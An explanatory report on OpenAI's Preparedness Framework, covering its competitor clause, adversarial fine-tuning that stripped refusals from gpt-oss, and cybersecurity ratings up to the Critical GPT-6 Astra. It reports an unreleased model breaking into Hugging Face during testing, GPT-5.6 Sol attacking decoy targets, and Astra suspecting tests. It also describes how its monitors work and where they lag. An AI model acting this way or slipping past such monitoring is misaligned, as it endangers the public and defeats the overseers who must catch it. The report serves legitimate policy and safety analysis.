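The change can apply only to the capability area concerned, so a rival's badly protected hacking model would not justify weaker safeguards against biological weapons. The 2023 framework had no such clause, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the London nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI.

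The first condition is easier to meet than the usual standard, which requires OpenAI to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk from its own model. Under the clause, that risk can be higher, as long as the model adds little to the danger that already exists.

The third condition compares safeguards but not capabilities. If a rival's model barely met the High threshold and OpenAI's far exceeded it, OpenAI could have better safeguards and still have the more dangerous product. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. The public acknowledgment doesn't have to name the rival or come before the release.

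### A common misreading

Under the framework's clause on competitors, a rival's release can change how strong OpenAI's safeguards must be, but it does not by itself permit OpenAI to release anything. The framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model whenever the safeguards are sufficient, whether or not a rival has released one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. When the framework came out, Goldman and Kahn described the clause too broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* described it more accurately, as an option to adjust requirements provided that overall risk does not increase.

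OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we may adjust our requirements", which could be misread as including the rules on what it may release. But in the next sentence it set out the conditions, including more protective safeguards. If the safeguards for a Critical model fell just short of the normal standard, OpenAI could still use the clause to lower the standard and then release the model. It might also be able to shorten a halt in development this way, because the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, and the clause does not exempt that standard from being lowered.

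### How rivals' models affect ordinary decisions

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. Under Section 4.2, the SAG considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for its downloadable gpt-oss models by looking at existing open models.

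None of the three conditions applies here. The SAG does not have to confirm anything rigorously, and OpenAI does not have to stay more protective than the rival or specifically announce that the comparison made a difference. OpenAI still has a general duty to publish its reasons for a major release, including any other context that was decisive. It should therefore mention the comparison in the system card if it decided the release, but could easily leave it out if it was only one factor.

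Section 4.2 applies the usual standard to a world that has become more dangerous, while section 4.3 lowers the standard. An outsider would struggle to tell these apart because the framework doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" numerically. OpenAI could reach much the same decision under either section, but only section 4.3 requires an announcement.

### When the argument holds

Suppose that 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. A rival's poorly protected model gives each group a 2% chance of success. OpenAI's model is just as capable, but its safeguards keep the chance down to 0.1%. OpenAI is considering cheaper safeguards that would let the chance rise to 1%, which is still half the rival's figure. The effect depends on which models the attackers use:

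| What the attackers do | Expected successes with strict safeguards | Expected successes with cheaper safeguards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 use the rival's model | 2.00 | 2.00 | None |
| 60 use the rival's model and 40 use OpenAI's | 1.24 | 1.60 | 29% |
| All 100 try both, with independent chances of success | 2.10 | 2.98 | 42% |

The argument holds in the first case, because OpenAI's strict safeguards aren't stopping anyone. In the other two cases they are stopping people, so loosening them makes a successful attack considerably more likely. OpenAI remains more protective than the rival in all three cases, so meeting this third condition does not show that the overall risk has stayed the same.

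Williams and colleagues give reasons to doubt that real attackers would behave as in the first case. Some may not know that a more dangerous model exists. Others may find it hard to switch, especially to an open model they would have to run themselves. Two models can also have different strengths, so an attacker could do better with both than with either. Many attackers would probably start with ChatGPT because it is so widely known.

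The argument is even weaker for a model that might cause harm by itself, because no attacker has to choose between models. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second such model could double that probability. If ten companies each released one and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event would be about 9.6%.

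This example also shows what can happen when every company reasons the same way. Each company adds roughly one percentage point to the total risk. The second raises it from 1% to 2%, which is clearly a meaningful increase, but the tenth raises it from 8.6% to 9.6%, only about a ninth more than before. If companies judge "meaningful" relative to the existing risk, later ones can more easily argue that their increase is not meaningful. The framework does not say whether OpenAI would look at the absolute or the relative increase.

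### Can OpenAI confirm what a rival has done?

Before using the clause, OpenAI would have to establish that the rival's model had crossed a threshold and lacked comparable safeguards. Williams and colleagues think both are very difficult to establish. A company's public claims about its model may be incomplete or exaggerated, and it may keep some safeguards secret. Outsiders can test how the model behaves, but this may not reveal all its safeguards.

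OpenAI's own record supports them on the first point. It has full access to its own models and still calls its High ratings in biology precautionary, so it is unlikely to be able to rigorously confirm a High rating for a competitor's model that it can study only from outside. Confirmation is easier when companies test each other's models, as they sometimes have, or when a model is open and anyone can download it.

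Mistakes here could also defeat the third condition. Suppose two companies' safeguards each let through 1% of attacks, but each company believes the other's failure rate is twice what it really is. The first thinks its rival lets through 2%, so it loosens its own safeguards to 1.5% and still believes it is more protective. The second now thinks the first lets through 3%, and loosens its own to 2.5%. Both are now less safe, even though they followed the rule honestly. The duty to share information is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the information is detailed enough to convince a competitor, and some of those details could help attackers.

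### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind allow

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks developers had published by October 2025 refer to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table compares OpenAI's clause with the current competitor provisions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

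| | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a comparison with rivals can help justify | Weaker safeguards in one capability area | Going ahead although the risk from AI across the industry is high | Accepting the remaining risk of misuse, or a lower level of security than recommended |
| How the company must compare with a poorly protected rival | More protective | No rule | Equal security can be enough |
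| Who approves | OpenAI Leadership, as usual | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the comparison plays a major role | The "appropriate governance function", as usual |
| What the company must publish about it | That it is making the change, and information to validate its claim to be more protective | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to get regulation | Nothing specific in its rules for accepting risk |

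Anthropic used to have a clause much like OpenAI's. Its May 2025 policy said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and that it would then press the US government to act. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy to address the problem of competitors with weaker safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second list on its own. The first list includes its existing protections against help with known biological weapons.

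Anthropic has also committed to being more cautious in some situations, depending on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. OpenAI's clause addresses only the case in which a competitor has weaker safeguards.

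Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as one factor among several, so its approach is closer to OpenAI's section 4.2 than to the clause. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few protections. It lists this factor for misuse but not for the risks of automated AI research and misalignment. This distinction is sensible because a second misaligned model adds to the danger from the first.

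OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is the strictest rule of its kind in the three documents. Anthropic has a stronger check on the decision to lower safeguards, because its chief executive cannot approve it alone. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, but its approval is not required.

### The race to the bottom

Critics attacked the clause as soon as it appeared. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a sign of a coming race to the bottom, and that competitive pressure rather than safety drives what these companies do. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race was already speeding up. Williams and colleagues describe how such a race might go. If companies measure themselves against their competitors, the least responsible one sets the baseline, and a single defector could lead the rest to cut their safeguards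 quickly.

The usual reply is that restraint by one company protects no one. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI has made a similar argument. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which summarizes a post by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, says that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI wants common rules instead, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls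 for collective action by the companies combined with government intervention.

This reply is a much better argument against pausing than for weakening safeguards. A company may fall behind if it stops training models, but it can keep training new ones while monitoring its users for signs of bioterrorism. The main drawbacks of monitoring are expense, delays and frustration for some biologists. The company's safeguards also protect people whenever an attacker would have used its model, as 40 of the 100 groups did in the example above.

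The law does not always accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues compare it to a case in which a worker gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable.

A better defense of the clause is that OpenAI can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, so without the clause it could still respond to a reckless rival by publishing a weaker policy. The clause at least commits it to conditions and a public statement. Stating the exception is also more honest than making a promise that only looks unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the drafting of Anthropic's new policy, says that Anthropic could always revise its commitments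 if competitors did not make similar ones, but that people easily got the impression it had bound itself to pause.

OpenAI's conditions would probably prevent the worst kind of race, in which each company sets its safeguards lower than the last company's, as long as the companies judged each other accurately. The conditions would still let OpenAI lower its safeguards most of the way to a reckless competitor's level.

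### Has OpenAI used the clause?

As of early December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. Because it promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, this is fairly good evidence that it has not made one. It is much weaker evidence that competitors' models have had no influence, because section 4.2 allows such influence without a separate announcement.

When OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it announced stronger monitoring and security instead of loosening its requirements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% overhead in computing power. OpenAI was therefore willing to devote substantial computing power to safety, but this did not test the clause, which applies only when a competitor has failed to use comparable safeguards.

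## How was the framework applied to gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download?

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a license that lets anyone use and alter them. The larger model fits on a single high-end GPU, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three Tracked Categories. It also found that the model stayed below High in biology and cybersecurity after OpenAI staff trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it.

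### Why the usual safeguards don't work

Most of the safeguards OpenAI uses for ChatGPT depend on the model running on OpenAI's computers. People who download gpt-oss run it on their own computers, so OpenAI can't monitor their conversations, check who they are or ban them. OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning the models (training them further). OpenAI acknowledged this in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and noted that it could neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

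OpenAI's changes to gpt-oss's training data seem to have achieved little as a safeguard. The company had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. This might have survived fine-tuning, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. With refusals trained out of both, they did about equally well on biology tests.

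OpenAI therefore had to base its case for release on the model's capabilities. The framework requires no safeguards against misuse for a model rated below High. A High model with public weights would need safeguards that an attacker could not remove, and OpenAI had none, so a High rating would probably have stopped the release. If OpenAI released the model after mistakenly rating it below High, it could not recall the weights.

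### How OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous

OpenAI said in 2023 that it would test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain an existing model but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

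OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking puzzles, using the same training software as for its own reasoning models. It did not release these versions. OpenAI did no similar training for self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold in that category and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

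OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had rated below High in April. The table combines biology results from the paper and the model card, which used slightly different versions of gpt-oss.

| Test | Human score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about making biological weapons | About 20% (experts) | Above | Worse |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above | Worse |
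| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below | About equal |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% (strong experts) | Below | Worse |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Worse |

On four further biology tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

In cybersecurity, the version trained for hacking scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. OpenAI also gave the models five simulated networks to attack, and no model completed any scenario unaided. Wallace and colleagues took a poor result on these networks as a strong sign that a model lacked skills needed to carry out attacks by itself, though they did not think a good result would prove that a model was High.

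The SAG reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even after "robust fine-tuning" with OpenAI's best training software.

### Was "below o3" low enough?

The conclusion is convincing for cybersecurity, where even o3 was far from the threshold, but less convincing for biology. OpenAI had just described its earlier models as "on the cusp" of High, so being slightly worse than o3 left little room for error. OpenAI had also rated ChatGPT Agent High even though it fell short on the published laboratory procedures.

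OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-5, which it could still monitor and withdraw after release, than with gpt-oss, which it couldn't. It released GPT-5 the same week and treated it as High in biology, although GPT-5 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss had both done about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Treating GPT-5 as High did little to hold it back because the safeguards were ready, but doing the same for gpt-oss would probably have prevented its release.

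The scores give some support for rating gpt-oss below High. It did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests. A year later, OpenAI published four indicative thresholds for High in biology for GPT-6 Astra. gpt-oss missed at least three of them, while Astra missed only one. The rating was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but OpenAI did not leave the margin for error it had left with ChatGPT Agent.

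### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They received a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, which let them suggest changes before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI later said it had not asked outsiders to repeat the work because the fine-tuning took so many resources.

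The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It added a test based on unpublished laboratory procedures, which a model could not have seen during training. It trained the biology version on more tasks like the ones where it was weakest, tried stronger supporting software for hacking tasks, and reported separately how often a model failed because it refused. It also fixed a version of the test on published laboratory procedures that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models on it.

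OpenAI gave reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| In all tests, have the model produce several attempts and select the best | OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from rerunning the rest |
| Stop using the published laboratory procedures to decide whether a model is High | The test was imperfect but measured something the others missed |
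| Estimate how much an open model could add by answering where closed models refuse | Closed models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of these tests, so the result would reveal little |

The last reason is a fair objection to the proposed test, but the risk remains unmeasured. An attacker could ask ChatGPT for the innocent-looking parts of a project and use gpt-oss for the rest.

METR (2025) describes the review's limits in more detail. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, though it says its conclusions did not change.

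METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, only partially addressed. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgment. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had pushed the model's capabilities, but not how capable the model would have had to be to count as High. OpenAI partly answered this complaint in 2026, after gpt-oss had been released, by publishing the thresholds for Astra.

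### Could someone else do better later?

Wallace said the aim was to estimate "a rough 'upper bound'" on the harm attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But in the model card, OpenAI says the hacking results are probably lower bounds, because better supporting software or methods could raise them substantially.

The upper bound is a plausible estimate of what most attackers could have managed in August 2025. Few of them had OpenAI's training software or staff, and assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. Several attempts to improve the model's performance further also had little effect. Taking the most common of its many answers to each biology question made no difference, and none of the extra methods tried for hacking added more than four percentage points.

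The estimate is a much weaker limit on what people might do with the same weights in later years. Wallace and colleagues concede their training data was fairly small and had gaps, such as the absence of real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple supporting software, although other researchers had got better results by letting a model divide work among several copies of itself. They also did not try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out.

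The model's failures at hacking are another reason for doubt. It misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and better supporting software can compensate for some of them. OpenAI had already seen this kind of effect with o3-mini, whose coding score depended heavily on its tools. In later guidance on outside testing, OpenAI wrote that claims about capability are "only as strong as the elicitation behind them", where elicitation means the effort to bring out what a model can do.

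Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group looking for flaws in public code on its own machines, but would deter someone who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The threat model also left out anyone with much greater resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A terrorist could download those weights without paying for any of the training.

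None of this shows that gpt-oss has since become dangerous. But OpenAI tested it against the methods available in 2025, and it can't take the weights back if better methods appear.

### How much did the other open models matter?

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what people could already do in biology with open models. The framework did not require this comparison for a model below High, and OpenAI was not applying the marginal risk clause. Still, Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI put more emphasis on the added harm than in previous releases, because it could do little after publishing the weights.

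At first, the main comparison was with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese model. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the assessment. OpenAI added them to its own tests and found that, on most of these, at least one open model came close to gpt-oss. It concluded that the release would not significantly advance the frontier. SecureBio had finished its analysis before it could test the two later models, so the comparison with them relied on OpenAI's own work.

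The comparison was unfair to the other open models because OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss. They might have scored higher with the same treatment, which strengthens the conclusion. But an average over several tests can hide an important difference. On the test of unpublished laboratory procedures, which measures practical knowledge that novices tend to lack, both the original and fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models.

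Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. A model that fits on one GPU is cheaper to run and modify than a much larger one with the same score, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could affect the added risk.

Their most important warning is about relying on such comparisons repeatedly. If five releases each beat the best existing open model by four points, the score rises by 20 points, even though each developer could call its own contribution small. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of risk too. For gpt-oss, the High threshold provided that check, because OpenAI measures it against the tools of 2021, not the latest open model. The comparison made the release easier to defend, but the decision depended mainly on the finding that the model was below High.

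### Later open-weight releases

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against a policy supplied by the user. OpenAI fine-tuned them from gpt-oss without adding any biology or cybersecurity data. It concluded that its earlier worst-case estimate also applied to them, so it did not repeat the exercise (*Technical Report*, 2025). This is sensible for the models themselves, but the conclusion has all the weaknesses of the first estimate.

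In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text so that people can remove it. It has 1.5 billion parameters, about 1% as many as gpt-oss-120b, and produces labels instead of written answers. Its model card has no section on the Preparedness Framework, which is reasonable for a tool that can't write instructions.

In late November 2026, the latest cards on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included none for a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. Such a model would be harder to justify now, because OpenAI has rated even the smaller GPT-5.6 models High in biology, so it could not argue that a comparable open model was below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They suggested research on models that resist retraining for harmful tasks, and investment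 in society's ability to withstand biological attacks and cyberattacks.

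## What happened when models reached High and then Critical in cybersecurity?

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical less than seven months later. It delayed parts of Astra's development, monitored the model much more closely and limited access to its strongest hacking abilities to vetted users. However, it did not stop all work on Astra, and it did not update the framework before a model reached Critical, although it had said it expected to.

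### The approach to High

In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 27% of the capture-the-flag problems that OpenAI uses to test hacking skill. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76%. OpenAI published both figures in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The comparison probably exaggerates how fast OpenAI's models were improving in general, because GPT-5 was a general-purpose model and OpenAI had trained Codex-Max for software engineering.

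OpenAI still rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, but predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". It gave GPT-5.2-Codex the same rating and forecast. In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though every new model could reach High, and that it would soon give people who work on cyberdefense access to more of its models' abilities than ordinary users get. The forecast was right, and OpenAI had begun to prepare before it needed the safeguards.

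OpenAI's December post described High a little differently from the framework. A model would qualify if it could develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The second criterion clearly covers a model that makes human hackers more capable without replacing them, while the framework's wording leaves unclear whether such a model qualifies. When OpenAI later rated a model High, though, it used the framework's wording.

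### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first High model

That model was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the rating. OpenAI had looked at past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills, and it had a test for each of them:

- Capture-the-flag problems test whether a model can find and exploit flaws.
- Cyber Range tests whether it can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.
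- CVE-Bench tests whether it can break into web applications consistently, which matters to an attacker who wants to work at scale or avoid notice.

A High model would have to pass all three tests, but passing them did not prove that a model was High. The simulated networks, for example, had no defenders who might notice an intruder. OpenAI therefore used the tests mainly to rule out High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule it out and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

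This rule is clearer than the reasoning OpenAI gave for its first High ratings in biology, but small differences can decide a model's rating. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag problems and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, where the older model scored 87%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, so those three points may have helped to change the rating, even though the older model was probably almost as useful to an attacker.

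Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". This was less cautious than the system card, as OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High. Some later reports wrongly name GPT-5.6 Sol as the first High model. OpenAI itself dates its first High model in cybersecurity to February.

| Model | Date | Cybersecurity rating |
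|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then GPT-5.2-Codex | From November 2025 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | 9 July 2026 | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | Critical |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | High |

Unlike a High rating in the other two categories, a High rating in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI explains in the framework that a model that could get around its sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. This requirement later figured in a legal complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex.

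### From "cannot rule out" to release

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking skills. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI attributes the pause to this incident rather than to the framework's requirement to halt work on a Critical model, and it treated the later restrictions on Astra as an additional step.

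On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

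On **18 August**, OpenAI said a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. So was its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. It added that work that met the new rules had continued, and that it was moving safety research to the more secure systems first.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

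**1 September.** OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

**3 September.** OpenAI released Astra, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI had much less warning that a model might reach Critical than it had for High. It publicly predicted that a model would reach High in cybersecurity more than two months before it released one, but it decided that Astra might be Critical and announced this within a day. Only four weeks earlier, it had released GPT-5.6 Sol with a High rating.

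#### The new monitoring

OpenAI had already monitored its internal agents and main training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. According to Constantin, OpenAI had underestimated the abilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face, and so was not monitoring it.

In the new system, small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the model seems to have broken a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

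Up to an hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. This may be quick enough to interrupt a model that is still looking for a flaw, since Astra took many hours to break into well-protected software in OpenAI's tests. It may be too slow if the model already has a working attack.

OpenAI measures the monitoring's overhead of roughly 20% against the computing power used for the monitored activity, not against all its computing power, so Constantin's phrase "a fifth of the machine" overstates it. The overhead is still substantial for a safeguard that, if all goes well, finds nothing.

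### How strong was the evidence that Astra was Critical?

The best evidence came from attacks on real products in which OpenAI's experts supervised but suggested no ideas. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

OpenAI reports that Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer outside the browser's sandbox. This took 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

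These results are close to what the framework describes as Critical. By the time of the browser test, models were already good at exploiting flaws that someone else had found. The harder part of the Critical definition is finding new ones without guidance. Astra found new flaws without guidance and exploited them. In a test where OpenAI asked it to exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws, it also found and used two unknown ones.

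The other tests show how large the step from GPT-5.6 Sol was:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Carry out long attacks | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
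| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used in OpenAI's own internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The Sandbox Bench result may be the most worrying for OpenAI. All but one of the flaws in that test were previously unknown, and the software included tools for running code and for controlling what a system can send to the internet. OpenAI says it has further layers of security around these tools, so it does not depend on them alone.

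Astra may not have fully met the definition, which requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts published results for only one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra also successfully attacked browsers, phones and cloud databases, but no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI may have got stronger results partly because it gave Astra web access, many assistants and the highest level of effort, while Irregular tested the model without public internet access.

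OpenAI nevertheless said that Astra met the threshold. It did not call the rating precautionary, although it does so in biology. I think this was the right decision. Astra had broken into two products that many people rely on, and waiting for it to break into more would have delayed the safeguards without making the model any safer.

### The safeguards at release

OpenAI planned both for a malicious user directing Astra to attack something and for Astra attacking without being asked. It considered three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that causes billions of dollars in losses.

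#### Against malicious users

Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison overstates Astra's advantage because OpenAI used attacks designed to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI took half of the attacks from an automated attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar ones.

The figure also leaves out the filters and account bans that OpenAI uses with the released model. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse most requests that could help with either attack or defense.

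OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies also attacked the full system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to open up forbidden requests and leave the model able to do the work well. These criteria are a sensible way to set priorities, since some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse, but the testers may still have gotten some forbidden answers.

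#### Against the model itself

OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack something on its own initiative by adding decoy targets to the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that was running during the Hugging Face incident. A model could attack these decoys instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

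This is a large improvement, but a model might behave well because it suspects a test. When OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work inside the company, in about 9% of tasks Astra's reasoning showed signs that it thought it was being tested, compared with under 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not prove a model is reliable in all settings.

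OpenAI therefore extended its internal monitoring system to customers whose agents run on Astra. The system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The external monitoring also has gaps. It runs alongside the agent's work rather than approving each step, so a harmful action can happen before the system reacts. For some requests from other companies' software, it cannot link the steps together or pause the conversation. It can also stop legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this may affect long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API ends.

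### Did OpenAI do what the 2025 framework required?

The framework allowed OpenAI to release Astra if the safeguards were sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation after seeing the internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. As with the first High models in biology, OpenAI did not publish a maximum acceptable risk.

Whether OpenAI followed the rules on development is less clear.

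#### The halt

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Some Astra training continued throughout August. Axios described the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow down, which is weaker than the framework's wording.

OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply until 1 September, when it formally rated Astra Critical. On this reading, the rule would have required no halt, because OpenAI announced that day that the safeguards were already sufficient. A company could then avoid any halt by continuing to train a model until it had finished testing it. The framework also says that models *forecast* to reach Critical need extra safeguards during development, and OpenAI had started to restrict work on Astra on 7 August.

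A better defense depends on the word "specified". The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified what safeguards are needed, not until they are working. A separate rule then requires adequate protection while development continues. If OpenAI had a Critical standard by 7 August, it could allow work that met the standard and pause the rest, which is roughly what it did.

OpenAI published its requirements in stages:

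| Date | What OpenAI had published |
|---|---|
| 7 August | A short list of controls for developing Astra, including isolated testing, limits on network access, encryption of the weights and monitoring |
| 18 August | More detailed rules for isolating work, testing security and responding to alerts |
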